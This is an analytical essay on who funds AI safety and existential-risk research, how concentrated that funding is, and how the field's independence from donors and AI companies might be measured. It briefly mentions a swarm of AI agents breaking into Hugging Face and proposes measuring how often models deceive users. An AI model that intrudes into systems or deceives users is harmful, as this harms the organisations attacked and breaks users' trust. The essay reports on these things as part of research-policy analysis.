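Computer scientists publish much of their best work at peer-reviewed conferences. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) used language models to classify the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics. The number of safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 (0.5% of the total) to 1,282 in 2025 (6.4%). That year they overtook papers on AI ethics, which concern harms such as discrimination and loss of privacy. In a sample, a second language model's decisions about which papers to include matched the final decisions 85% of the time.

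Silva counted a paper as safety research if its main aim was to align, interpret or secure highly capable AI systems against dangers such as misuse, loss of control and catastrophe. This definition follows AI companies' safety policies and the field's research agendas, including one from Anthropic. It leaves out general work on making models reliable. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025), a study of co-authorship, uses a broader definition that includes robustness and explainability. *AI safety*, from Georgetown's Emerging Technology Observatory, uses a still broader one. It lists 11,829 articles with an American author between 2019 and 2024, or 21% of the total. That implies about 56,000 articles worldwide, compared with the 2,182 papers Silva found in six years of conferences.

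The growth continued in 2026, when 999 of the 11,979 papers (8.3%) at ICLR and ICML, two of the largest machine learning conferences, were about safety, on a definition similar to Silva's. Most of the new authors seem to come from outside the field's institutions. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers at ICLR, ICML and a third large conference, NeurIPS, had a link to a known safety organisation or funder. In 2026, only about 16% of safety papers did. The true figure is probably higher, because some authors thank a mentor or funder deep in an appendix. Still, this is the best evidence that machine learning is absorbing the field, since many of these authors apparently don't rely on safety grants.

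Some of the growth may be low-quality work. *An analysis of AI generated content*, by the chairs of a workshop on interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), reports that submissions more than doubled in seven months and that a noticeable share resembled "AI slop". The main conferences usually have higher standards than workshops, so their referees probably reject more of this work.

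### What referees reward

Nearly three-quarters of Silva's safety papers are about interpretability, training models to behave as intended, or red-teaming, in which researchers attack a model to find its weaknesses. Machine learning referees can easily judge such work because it produces measurements. About 94% of the safety papers rely on automated metrics, and about 1% study people. Only 28 papers (1.3%) are mainly about dangerous capabilities, biological risks, models that scheme against their users, or ways to control such models. These subjects are close to the fears that led donors to fund the field.

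The figure of 28 understates interest in these four subjects because Silva gave each paper one main subject, so a red-teaming paper that also tests for deception counts only as red-teaming. A broader classification of papers at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, running into 2026, puts about 4% in the four subjects. Researchers also publish a lot of work on scheming and control in reports and on web forums. But a doctoral student who wants a job in computer science has good reason to choose interpretability over control, much as young economists had little reason to take up Herbert Simon's questions.

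Silva complains that only 11% of safety papers mention harm to people or social groups, and that none names Black communities. Silva acknowledges that this is partly because the definitions classify most research on racial bias as ethics. Silva also found that several papers showed that safety measures, such as filters for toxic language, harmed racialised users, especially speakers of African American English, but presented the harm as an ethics problem. The definitions don't explain this as easily. A field can therefore stop needing its donors' money and still keep a narrow view of which harms fall within its scope.

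### Professors and doctoral students

Specialists in interpretability can teach ordinary machine learning courses, which makes them easy to hire. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, an associate professor at MIT, leads an alignment group there. Vincent Conitzer, a professor at Carnegie Mellon, directs a lab whose work includes the risks of interactions between AI systems. Neither professor's post ends when a particular grant does. Some researchers instead leave universities for smaller organizations. Daniel Murfet, a mathematician who once had the equivalent of tenure at the University of Melbourne, now heads research at Timaeus, the small group from which some of Resolution's founders came.

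Doctoral students are more exposed to losing their funding. Mace AI, a security company that tests AI agents by attacking them, is paying for one student at the University of Virginia to work on interpretability and safety, according to UVA School of Data Science's *As AI Agents Advance, New Fellowship Backs UVA Safety Research*. The fellowship covers the 2026–27 academic year and can be renewed by the company. An American doctorate usually takes about five years, so the laboratory will need other money if Mace AI does not renew it. The company has a lasting use for people with these skills, as drug companies had for molecular biologists, so it is also a possible employer for students.

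### A society and a journal

The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI) tries to bring the safety and ethics communities together. Stuart Russell, who founded Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, chaired the steering committee that prepared the association, which became a nonprofit in November 2024. CDAC Network, a humanitarian organisation that has joined as an affiliate, says IASEAI has more than 2,000 members. Its council includes people from IBM and the AI company Hugging Face, as well as from charities and research institutes. More than 800 researchers from 65 countries attended its second conference, in Paris in 2026, according to Forbes' *As Davos & India Celebrated AI, Paris Sounded The Alarm*.

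Despite its size, the association is not self-supporting. The Future of Life Institute's page *International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI)* (2026) lists two grants the institute recommended to it, $1.85 million in February 2025 and $1.95 million in July 2026. To replace the second grant, 2,000 members would have to pay $975 each, which few learned societies could charge. Tallinn, one of the field's first donors, also remains connected to the new association through his ties to the institute.

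The Alignment Journal began inviting papers in 2026 and planned to open submissions to everyone that October. *An Alignment Journal*, an earlier proposal, says researchers wanted one partly because reviews on web forums can be very thorough for popular papers but are often shallow for the rest, and universities give reviewers little credit for them. It adds that workshops do not provide the formal publications academics need for their careers.

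The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which pools gifts from several donors, is funding the journal's first year. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which Tallinn also supports, has added more money, and the company NTT Research has given in-kind support. Coefficient Giving is not among the funders the journal acknowledges. Eight senior editors have authority over all scholarly decisions. They include Hadfield-Menell and Benjamin Van Roy, a Stanford professor who also leads a team at Google DeepMind. The advisers, who do not normally handle papers, include Conitzer, Geoffrey Irving of Resolution, and Jacob Tsimerman, a mathematician at the University of Toronto and OpenAI. An author who criticises Google DeepMind would want an editor other than Van Roy to handle the paper, and the board is big enough to arrange that.

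The editors want claims that would still matter if any particular model or benchmark disappeared, such as theorems or precise conceptual arguments. They will decline most benchmark papers, and tests of dangerous capabilities that add nothing to theory. They welcome rigorous experiments on misalignment in advanced models. The journal could suit theorists better than the conferences do, but much of the work on dangerous capabilities and research on AI governance would still have to be published elsewhere.

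### The companies as employers

Safety researchers and AI companies have been close from the start. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the first organisations to work on the risk of extinction from AI. Campos and Schiff recount in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector* that Yudkowsky introduced DeepMind's founders to the institute's lead donor, Peter Thiel, who became DeepMind's first investor. Thiel therefore helped fund both early work on AI risk and one of the companies that safety researchers now study.

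Companies can offer these researchers much more than universities can. Many Anthropic employees will become millionaires as they sell their shares, according to Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. Company staff can also run experiments whose computing costs would quickly use up an academic grant. They can examine a model before its release, change how it is trained and read records of its behaviour during training, whereas outsiders can usually study only models that are already available to the public.

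Researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic appear on at most about 10% of the roughly 2,300 safety papers at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS since 2019, a smaller share than the companies' advantages might suggest. Google DeepMind's researchers appear on 107, OpenAI's on 74 and Anthropic's on 51. Authors thank Open Philanthropy in 120. But the companies publish many of their safety results on their own websites, so conference papers are a poor guide to their output or the size of their teams.

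*The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026), which covers AI as a whole from 2014 to 2024, found that a falling share of papers at five conferences had company authors. Since 2018, though, those papers have tended to document their methods better than purely academic ones. The paper suggests that the work companies still submit may be essentially academic research by people with academic backgrounds. If so, the published papers are an unusually open part of companies' work.

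A researcher who leaves a donor-funded nonprofit for an AI company no longer depends on the founding donor. But the company makes the systems whose dangers the researcher studies, and it controls access to much of the evidence. It may also pay the researcher partly in shares, which could fall if the findings alarm customers or regulators. The founding donor may well be the safer source of money for research that might embarrass an AI company.

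After a swarm of AI agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI brought in Redwood Research as one of two main outside groups to analyse the breach, Smith reports. Redwood had received $36 million from Coefficient Giving the previous November, so it could risk displeasing OpenAI, but it still needed OpenAI's cooperation to do the work.

### What companies publish, and what they can hold back

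Supporters of company research can point to reinforcement learning from human feedback, which Paul Christiano originated at OpenAI. People compare a model's answers, and developers train the model to give more of the kind those people prefer. In 2022 OpenAI described how it had used the method to make GPT-3, then one of the largest language models, follow instructions. Outsiders could not have done this, because OpenAI had never released the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. OpenAI published the method, and many academics have since built on it. The method also made chatbots much better products, so OpenAI had little commercial reason to avoid the research.

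Those interests conflicted at Google in 2020, when managers asked Timnit Gebru, who helped lead the company's AI ethics team, to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models or remove the names of Google employees. Silva writes that the paper led to Google firing her, while Google said it had accepted her resignation. The paper came out the next year, with a university professor as its first author. Google could not stop Gebru's outside colleagues from publishing it, which is a good argument for joint projects between companies and universities.

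The paper was more about ethics than catastrophe, and one dispute doesn't show how often companies block research. Outsiders would rarely hear about cases in which an employee drops a paper or never proposes the study. A good gift agreement lets professors publish criticism of a donor without asking permission, but few companies would let their staff criticize the company in the same way.

### New donors with AI fortunes

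The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit left with a large stake in OpenAI after the company's 2025 restructuring, held about $167 billion in assets at the end of that year. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes a New York Times report that nearly all of this was equity in OpenAI or rights to its shares. The foundation started 2025 with about $14 million on hand and awarded about $41 million in grants that year. Its grantmaking has since sped up, and TMTPost's *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元* reports that it approved $1 billion in grants over eight months and has paid out several hundred million.

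Part of the money is for what the foundation calls AI resilience. In *Resilience in the age of AI*, Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, announced that the foundation was finalising more than $130 million in grants for this. He listed four areas: biological threats, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models, and AI's effects on young people. He did not say how much each would receive, so the share for AI safety research could be small. He wants independent institutions to evaluate models, which would be welcome, but their money would come from a foundation whose wealth depends on one of the companies they evaluate.

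Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. It plans to put 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund, and its seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity. The company's filing describes this pledge as voluntary and revocable (Sataua, 2026, *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*). Staff may also make large gifts, and *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports that these can be matched at up to three to one, so an employee's $1 million gift could become $4 million.

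| Source | Amount | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation, AI resilience | More than $130 million | Grants near completion when announced |
| OpenAI Foundation, AI resilience and life sciences | $25 billion | Expected "in the years ahead" |
| Anthropic's public benefit fund | About $75 billion at the listing valuation | Planned |
| Anthropic's founders | $112 billion at the listing price | Voluntary and revocable |
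| All new giving from leading US AI companies | $37–40 billion a year | Forecast |

Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe expected AI fortunes to create about $370 billion in new charitable assets. If donors spent 10% of that each year, they would give $37 billion a year. Alexander Berger of Coefficient Giving rounds this up to about $40 billion, or four or five times what the Gates Foundation spends. In *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, Olson (2026) expects sales of AI company shares to create the world's largest charities. But charities for global health and animal welfare are also hoping for this money, and nobody has promised a fixed portion to AI safety.

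### If AI shares fall

In October, the Anthropic founders' pledge was worth about $79 billion at the last private share price. When the company listed a month later, the pledge was worth $112 billion, though the founders had not promised a larger share of their wealth. Its value could fall just as fast. If the shares fell by half from the listing price, the pledge would be worth $56 billion and the public benefit fund about $37 billion. Many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, so they cannot protect their planned gifts from a fall before then. Pollard adds that recent turmoil at the chipmaker Nvidia has made charities wary of counting on the money.

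The OpenAI Foundation's promise of $25 billion looks safer because it is set in dollars. The foundation's assets could lose 80% of their 2025 value and still cover that sum on paper, but to pay the grants it would have to sell shares, perhaps while other investors were also selling.

Chen warned that donors who own the same kind of shares can all cut their giving at once. Suppose an institute receives $2 million a year from each of five people with AI fortunes. If AI shares fell by 60% and all five cut their gifts in proportion, its income would drop from $10 million to $4 million, the same as if one such donor had given the full $10 million. If a university and a government agency had replaced two of the five and kept paying, the institute would have $6.4 million. A crash might also lead AI companies to cut their safety teams, leaving fewer company jobs for researchers who lost their grants.

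More donors could still make researchers freer to disagree with any one of them. Someone Coefficient Giving turns down could ask the OpenAI Foundation, and a critic of OpenAI could approach people who made their money at Anthropic. Anthropic's donors also have their own individual opinions. But Smith describes Coefficient Giving as a favourite of Anthropic's executives and expects much of the new money to pass through it or the OpenAI Foundation. If he is right, many new donors may add only one large new group of grantmakers. Berger says his organisation is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation" and has no idea how much these donors will give through it.

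The hardest case is when a researcher concludes that all the AI companies should stop training more powerful models. If governments took that advice, nearly all the new donors could lose a lot of money. Some might fund the research anyway, because they made their pledges while warning that AI could be dangerous. Donors could reduce their conflict of interest by selling their shares first and using the cash to endow university posts, so that the researchers' funding wouldn't depend on the share price.

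## How to measure the independence of existential-risk and AI safety research

People who made fortunes in AI are becoming new donors to AI safety, but this doesn't by itself show that the field depends less on its founding donor's money. We can calculate that from grant records. Intellectual independence is harder to measure, because there is no record of the papers that researchers decided not to write. Some of the best methods for measuring it come from medicine, where researchers have long studied how a sponsor's money affects the results of drug trials.

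### The largest funder's share

According to *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025.

To turn these sums into shares of total funding, we need to know what other funders give. The November 2026 edition of the *AI safety funder bulletin* lists 13 funders, with their giving in 2025 and what they are likely to give in 2026. The Herfindahl index measures how concentrated funding is by adding the squares of the funders' shares, so one large share counts for far more than several small ones with the same total. A field with two equal funders would score 0.5, and one with four would score 0.25.

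| Funder | 2025 (share) | Share squared | Expected 2026 (share) | Share squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409m (72.2%) | 0.522 | $1,000m (54.0%) | 0.292 |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | 0 | $250m (13.5%) | 0.018 |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60m (10.6%) | 0.011 | $200m (10.8%) | 0.012 |
| Macroscopic | $30m (5.3%) | 0.003 | $100m (5.4%) | 0.003 |
| Astralis Foundation | No figure | – | $100m (5.4%) | 0.003 |
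| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35m (6.2%) | 0.004 | $64m (3.5%) | 0.001 |
| All others | $32m (5.7%) | 0.001 | $138m (7.5%) | 0.001 |
| Total | $566m | 0.54 | $1,852m | 0.33 |

The shares and the index are calculated from the bulletin's dollar amounts and do not appear in the bulletin itself. In 2025 the field's philanthropic funding was slightly more concentrated than if it had come equally from two funders. In 2026 it should be about as concentrated as if it came equally from three. In the bulletin's forecast, Coefficient Giving's share falls even though its giving more than doubles, because the other funders give over five times as much as in 2025.

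Much of that fall depends on the OpenAI Foundation's $250 million, which is the bulletin's estimate. By November the foundation had published no list of its AI resilience grants, and AI safety researchers had no way to apply to it. Without the foundation, Coefficient Giving's share in 2026 would be 62% and the index 0.42. The figure for Longview, which advises wealthy donors, is also uncertain. In July the bulletin doubled Longview's half-year growth to get about $350 million. The November edition instead uses a target of $200 million from a hiring page that Longview has since taken down.

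Coefficient Giving's row is uncertain too. The $409 million for 2025 includes $85 million from a fund for global catastrophic risks in general. If we use the $351 million that Coefficient Giving reports, its share drops to 69% and the index to 0.50. But its public grants database leaves out some of its largest recent grants, including the $160 million for Resolution. The table also counts some money twice. For example, Coefficient Giving gave $25.6 million over three years to BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that now makes its own grants, and the table counts those grants again under "All others".

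The index's biggest omission is spending by governments and AI companies, so it measures how concentrated the field's philanthropy is. Researchers employed by the UK's AI Security Institute or Google DeepMind do not appear in it.

### Whose money, and whose decision

Each row in the table is a grantmaker, and one donor can fund several grantmakers. Dustin Moskovitz provided $29 million of the $63 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in its main 2026 round, and Jaan Tallinn provided the rest. Moskovitz also promised about $5 million for the first round of Lightcone Commons, a new service that helps several donors choose grants together. Adding both sums to Coefficient Giving's row would raise its 2026 share from 54% to about 56%.

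A larger correction goes in the other direction, because not all of Coefficient Giving's money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. In 2025 Coefficient Giving directed over $1 billion to all its causes, including more than $200 million from other donors. It does not break this down by cause, but if other donors also supplied a fifth of its AI grants, the couple supplied about 58% of the field's philanthropy that year instead of 72%.

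We should count by donor to find out what would happen if Moskovitz's shares collapsed, but by grantmaker to find out how many others could approve a proposal that Coefficient Giving has rejected. It makes no difference to the researcher that some of the money she was refused belonged to donors other than Moskovitz.

The source of a donor's wealth also matters, since many of the new fortunes come from AI companies. Astralis, which pools gifts from over a dozen donors, refuses money from the major AI companies and their employees. Coefficient Giving invests in some AI and biosecurity companies, but said in October 2026 that by default it gives the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation, so that it has no financial interest in those companies when it funds AI policy. Researchers can easily record such policies, but would find it harder to work out how much of the field's total funding comes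 from people who own AI shares, because few donors publish their investments.

### Could anyone else pay?

Even an accurate figure for a donor's share of a field's funding can mislead, because it doesn't show how the money is distributed. Suppose a field has ten institutes with equal budgets, and one donor pays for half of the field. It might pay half the costs of all ten institutes, or all the costs of five. If the donor left, all ten would have to make painful cuts in the first case, while in the second, five would close and the other five would be unaffected.

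Jack Lewars, who advises major donors, proposes a test that avoids this problem, which is to ask whether another funder could become a grantee's majority funder if the main one withdrew. He thinks the answer is often no for the organisations that Coefficient Giving supports, in AI safety and in other causes.

Recent grants suggest that he is right about the largest AI safety groups. Coefficient Giving's staff recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research. The Survival and Flourishing Fund would have to spend more than half of its 2026 budget to replace that. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, is due to receive $68 million over three years, more than double what Coefficient Giving gave it in the previous four. These groups may become harder to rescue even as the field gains funders, because their budgets are growing.

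Counting a grantee's funders is not enough to measure its independence either, because one funder may give much more than the others or may have funded them. In *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*, the research group FAR.AI announced that it had raised that amount in 2025 and named five principal supporters, without giving their shares. They include Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, and Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which Open Philanthropy helped establish with $55 million.

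*Announcing Trace* introduced a database where anyone can look up an organisation's grants. By November 2026 it covered $3.5 billion of AI safety funding from more than 800 funders, so someone could use it to calculate the largest funder's share of each grantee's funding. The results would be rough. Manifund, which runs the database, warns that AI assigned most of the subject labels and that some totals are best guesses. For example, Manifund records $47 million for the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund but can trace only 9% of it to particular grants.

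### Two Coefficient Givings or one twice as big

Lewars argues that the field would be better off with a second Coefficient Giving than with one twice the size. His first reason is that one programme officer, deciding under uncertainty, can practically determine whether a grantee survives. He has sat in strategy meetings where people asked what Coefficient Giving would think of an idea. Since then the organisation has sped up its decisions, and a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. This helps applicants waiting for money, but it makes each officer's blind spots matter more.

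He adds that a scandal or a loss at a sole funder would damage everyone at once, as the collapse of FTX did on a smaller scale. A single organisation is also unlikely to judge both a $100,000 grant to a beginner and a $100 million grant to an institute well, since the two need different amounts of checking and tolerance for failure. A dominant funder also influences which subjects people consider worth proposing.

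Lewars also gives the case against his view. Experienced grantmakers are scarce, so new foundations might hire them away from the old ones and end up with the same opinions. New foundations that hired beginners instead would probably make worse grants for some years. Several funders also have to spend time coordinating, or they may pay for the same thing twice.

The objection Lewars takes most seriously is the unilateralist's curse, which means that when several people can each act alone, the most optimistic of them decides what happens. If five funders judge a harmful project separately, and each has a 10% chance of mistaking it for a good one, the chance that at least one of them pays for it is 41%. Lewars replies that this is a reason to have a handful of large professional funders who share their assessments, rather than only one, because nobody can talk a lone funder out of a mistake.

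He could also use the same arithmetic to make a better reply. If each funder has a 40% chance of rejecting a good but unusual project, all five will reject it only about 1% of the time. Which effect matters more depends on whether the field's harmful projects do more damage than its missed opportunities. Both effects shrink if the five funders hire people who think alike.

Lewars runs an advisory business for donors and manages his own fund, so he could gain if new donors spread their money more widely. He declares this and tells readers to discount his argument accordingly. He also exaggerates a little when he writes that Coefficient Giving almost always gives at least ten times as much to AI safety as any other funder. In 2025 it gave about seven times as much as Longview, and in 2026 it may give only four times as much as the OpenAI Foundation. His test for individual grantees does not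 depend on that claim and is more informative than the Herfindahl index.

### Cremer and Kemp's paper

The best-known dispute about donors' influence on the field's ideas began in December 2021, when Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp published their critique of existential-risk studies. Both worked at institutes that relied on the donors they were writing about, Cremer at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Kemp at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk.

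Cremer and Kemp say the field's dominant outlook, which they call the techno-utopian approach, combines three beliefs. Transhumanists think it valuable for people to become posthuman beings with longer and richer lives. Total utilitarians want as much well-being as possible, which can mean creating as many happy people as possible. Strong longtermists hold that in some situations we ought to choose whatever has the best expected effect on the distant future. Under the field's original definition of existential risk, a billion years of fair and sustainable life without major new technology would count as an existential catastrophe, as extinction would. Cremer and Kemp doubt that many people would agree. They cite a survey in which only 23.6% of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the family of theories that includes total utilitarianism.

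They also tried to use citations to measure how dominant this approach is. By May 2021, two papers by Nick Bostrom that set out the standard definitions had 1,046 citations between them, while one of the few papers to propose an alternative had 24. Bostrom's papers had more time to collect citations, since they were published in 2002 and 2013 and the alternative in 2018. But the gap is still large after adjusting for age, with Bostrom's papers averaging about 39 citations per paper per year and the alternative 8.

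Their evidence that money caused this is weaker. They list the field's main donors and note that Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, had written essays that strongly echoed the approach. But a donor may echo the approach simply because he read Bostrom and agreed with him.

In a forum post accompanying the paper, Cremer and Kemp said that they had lost friends, collaborators and mentors over it. They wrote that more than 20 people had reviewed drafts and that some of them, often senior scholars, had tried to stop its publication, mostly because they feared it would offend important funders. Cremer and Kemp added, "We don't know if these concerns are warranted."

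Several funders replied in the discussion that they were not. One grantmaker wrote that he would not hold such criticism against the authors or their institutions in any decision he made. Someone speaking for Open Philanthropy welcomed the paper's publication and said that whoever had predicted the funders' anger did not speak for the organisation. The head of EA Funds, a smaller grantmaker, offered to fund critiques of the movement's popular ideas. Other readers thought the paper tried to cover too much and made too many claims without arguing for them. One asked how people had tried to prevent publication and whether the threat to funding was real.

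The replies are good evidence that these funders did not intend to punish anyone. But the reviewers may still have been sincere about their fears, and fear alone can suppress criticism in a field. It is also hard to know how typical the episode was, because the reviewers are anonymous and only one side has described what they said. The paper still became a chapter in an academic anthology on global risk in 2024.

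### Asking people what they held back

Later accounts of self-censorship are mostly anecdotal, and they are mixed. The post *Speak the truth even if your voice trembles* reports that people in the San Francisco area's effective altruism and rationalist communities repeatedly admitted being reluctant to voice disagreement, though its author warns that this is based on personal experience, not a survey. In the discussion of *Who is uncomfortable critiquing who around EA*, one critic of the movement says that effective altruists had responded to criticism more openly than many other communities. Both accounts may be accurate, since the experiences of people who criticise in public are a poor guide to those of people who stay silent.

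A survey could do better if its organisers took no money from the funders it asked about. The organisers should ask about actions instead of feelings: "In the past two years, have you dropped or softened a criticism of an organisation that funds you, or might fund you?" They should also include people who have left the field or failed to get a grant, because current grantees, though the easiest to reach, are the people the funding system has served well.

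Some people won't answer honestly even if a survey is anonymous, because in a small field a job title and a city can identify them. Social scientists get around this with a list experiment. They show half the respondents four harmless statements, such as "I have attended a conference this year", and ask only how many are true. The other half see the same four plus "I have held back criticism of a funder". If the first group averages 1.9 and the second 2.2, about 30% of people have probably held something back, though nobody can tell which ones. But with 200 people in each group, the margin of error could easily be 20 percentage points, so the method would detect a widespread problem but could miss a modest one.

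### Who sits on the panels, and who cites whom

Records of who judges grants are easier to collect. Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of former Google chief Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, has a five-member advisory board for its AI safety programme. One member runs the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, and another, Ajeya Cotra, left Coefficient Giving in 2025. Lightcone Commons has confirmed 15 evaluators, including the head of the Transformative AI Fund and one of that fund's two advisers. The simplest measure would be the share of these seats held by people with a tie to a second funder. On the Schmidt board, that share is two out of five.

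Some overlap is inevitable in a small field, and a person who has worked for two funders may disagree with both. The trend over several years would reveal more than one year's figure. A list of evaluators can also mislead readers about who decides. The Survival and Flourishing Fund used 12 evaluators in 2026 and kept two of them anonymous. The company that runs its process later admitted that some applications the evaluators wanted to fund had not gone forward. It now also consults nine outside organisations on disputed grants, including FAR.AI, which the fund has supported. The company says that this panel only gives opinions, but it still allows a group that competes for grants to comment on other applicants' grants.

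Citations and joint papers can show whether a funder's grantees mainly cite and work with one another. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* uses co-authorship to measure how separate safety researchers are from ethics researchers, and the same method could measure how separate grantees are from non-grantees. Suppose Coefficient Giving's grantees write 10% of the recent papers on a subject, but 40% of their references to recent work on it, excluding self-citations, are to one another's papers. They would be citing each other four times as often as expected by chance. They might have a good reason, such as working on the same narrow problem, so their citations should be compared with those of outsiders who study that problem too.

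*Studying People to Study AI* (2026) recommends that anyone reviewing a body of research also examine whose work other researchers build on and whose they ignore. It also argues that researchers learn which methods a funder values from the wording of its call for proposals, before they have written anything. For example, a computational paper can cost under $1,000, whereas a rigorous study of how people interact with AI can cost hundreds of thousands, and a call written around technical alignment gives researchers little reason to propose such a study. Old calls are public, so it would be fairly easy to count how often they invite each kind of work.

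### What drug trials can teach

None of these measures shows that a funder changed what anyone concluded. Since the mid-1990s, medical researchers have published hundreds of studies on whether funders influence conclusions, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. They can study this because most clinical trial reports declare who paid and many trials address similar questions.

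*Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) combined 75 of these studies, covering more than 8,000 trials. Trials paid for by a product's manufacturer had more favourable results and conclusions than other trials, and the standard checks for poor methods did not explain the difference. In the six studies that compared conclusions with results, the two agreed about 17% less often when industry had paid. Readers who relied on the conclusions of an industry-funded paper would therefore be misled more often than those who read its results tables.

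A simple comparison like this may still be unfair to the companies, which might mainly fund trials of drugs they have good reason to think will work. *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) avoids this problem by comparing trials of the same psychiatric drugs with different sponsors. The antidepressant Effexor did better than its rival Prozac in 12 of the 14 trials that Effexor's manufacturer funded, but in only one of the three trials that somebody else funded. Across all the drugs, a drug appeared 49% more effective, and was 43% more likely to show a statistically significant benefit, when its manufacturer had sponsored the trial.

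Oostrom found that the sponsored trials had similar patients, doses and lengths to the others, so their design explained little of the effect. Most of it arose because trials that made the sponsor's drug look good were more likely to be published. The effect became smaller after 2005, when leading journals began to require researchers to register a trial before starting it, which makes a missing result easier to notice.

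Another study offers weak evidence that a second funder makes research more honest. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* examined 409 prominent trials with at least some industry money. Where industry was the only funder, 92% favoured the sponsor's product, compared with 80% where others had shared the cost. But unlike Oostrom, it did not compare trials of the same drugs, and companies may choose to fund trials of their most promising products alone.

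### A similar study of AI safety

Nobody seems to have published a comparable study of existential-risk or AI safety research. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025) is one of the nearest, and covers the neighbouring field of natural language processing. It argues that researchers in that field depend on companies for data and computing power, which makes universities vulnerable. Counting the authors with such ties would be a useful start, but their conclusions would still have to be compared with those of other authors.

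The closest equivalent to testing the same two drugs is for several teams to run the same safety test on the same AI model. For instance, a company's own staff, a donor-funded nonprofit and a government institute could each measure how often a model deceives its users. If the company consistently reported lower rates, we would suspect that it wanted to reassure customers. A nonprofit whose donor gives out of fear of AI might be tempted to report rates that are too high. We can learn little about the size of either bias from the effect in medicine, because Coefficient Giving, unlike a drug company, doesn't sell a product.

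Much of the field's work is too varied for this. A broader study could start with a funder's public claims, such as Coefficient Giving's view that transformative AI may arrive within the next few years. Readers who did not know who funded each paper would mark whether it supported the claim, contradicted it or did neither. The study would then compare the funder's grantees with other authors on the same question. If 5% of the grantees' papers contradicted the claim and 25% of the others did, the funder would have supported a group that disagreed with it unusually rarely.

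The funder's choice of grantees could produce that result by itself. To test whether the grants changed anyone's views, a study could compare what funded applicants and those who narrowly missed out published before and after the decision. Suitable comparison groups already exist. The Alignment Project turned down 41 of the 101 teams on its shortlist. A 2026 round by grantmaking.ai, a smaller scheme, drew 581 applications. Its reviewers endorsed 91 and it funded 33, so at least 58 endorsed applicants got nothing. But its grants averaged about $30,000, which is probably too little to affect what someone believes about AI, so the Alignment Project's much larger grants would be a better test.

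A study of published papers would also miss work that was never published, which is the main problem in medicine. Funders could publish a short plan for each research grant when they award it, then check three years later which results had been published. Many projects change direction for good reasons, so a missing paper would only be a reason to ask what happened.

### Six indicators

A small team could track the field's independence with six indicators, repeated every year or two.

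| Indicator | Data needed | Where the data are now |
|---|---|---|
| Largest funder's share and Herfindahl index, counted by grantmaker and again by donor | Yearly grants, plus government and company spending | Partly in Trace, with little on companies |
| Share of grantees that get over half their income from one funder and could not replace it | Each organisation's income by source, and other funders' usual grant sizes | Mostly in the grantees' own accounts |
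| Share of board and panel seats held by people with ties to a second funder | Names and past employers of everyone who judges grants | Public for some funders, though a few evaluators are anonymous |
| How much grantees cite one another compared with outsiders on the same problem | References and funding statements from papers | Citations are public, but many funding statements are incomplete |
| How often grantees contradict the funder compared with applicants who narrowly missed a grant | Ranked applications and later papers | With the funders |
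| Share of researchers who have held back criticism of a funder | A survey run by people whom the funder does not pay | Not yet collected |

Journals could improve the fourth indicator by requiring authors to declare their funding and other interests in a standard form, which *Studying People to Study AI* also recommends. The fifth can be measured only if funders share confidential records with outside researchers. It works best for public competitions. Coefficient Giving usually finds grantees through its own research, so it has few applicants who narrowly missed out to compare them with. But in 2025 it held an open call for technical AI safety research, and the applicants it turned down would be a good place to start.
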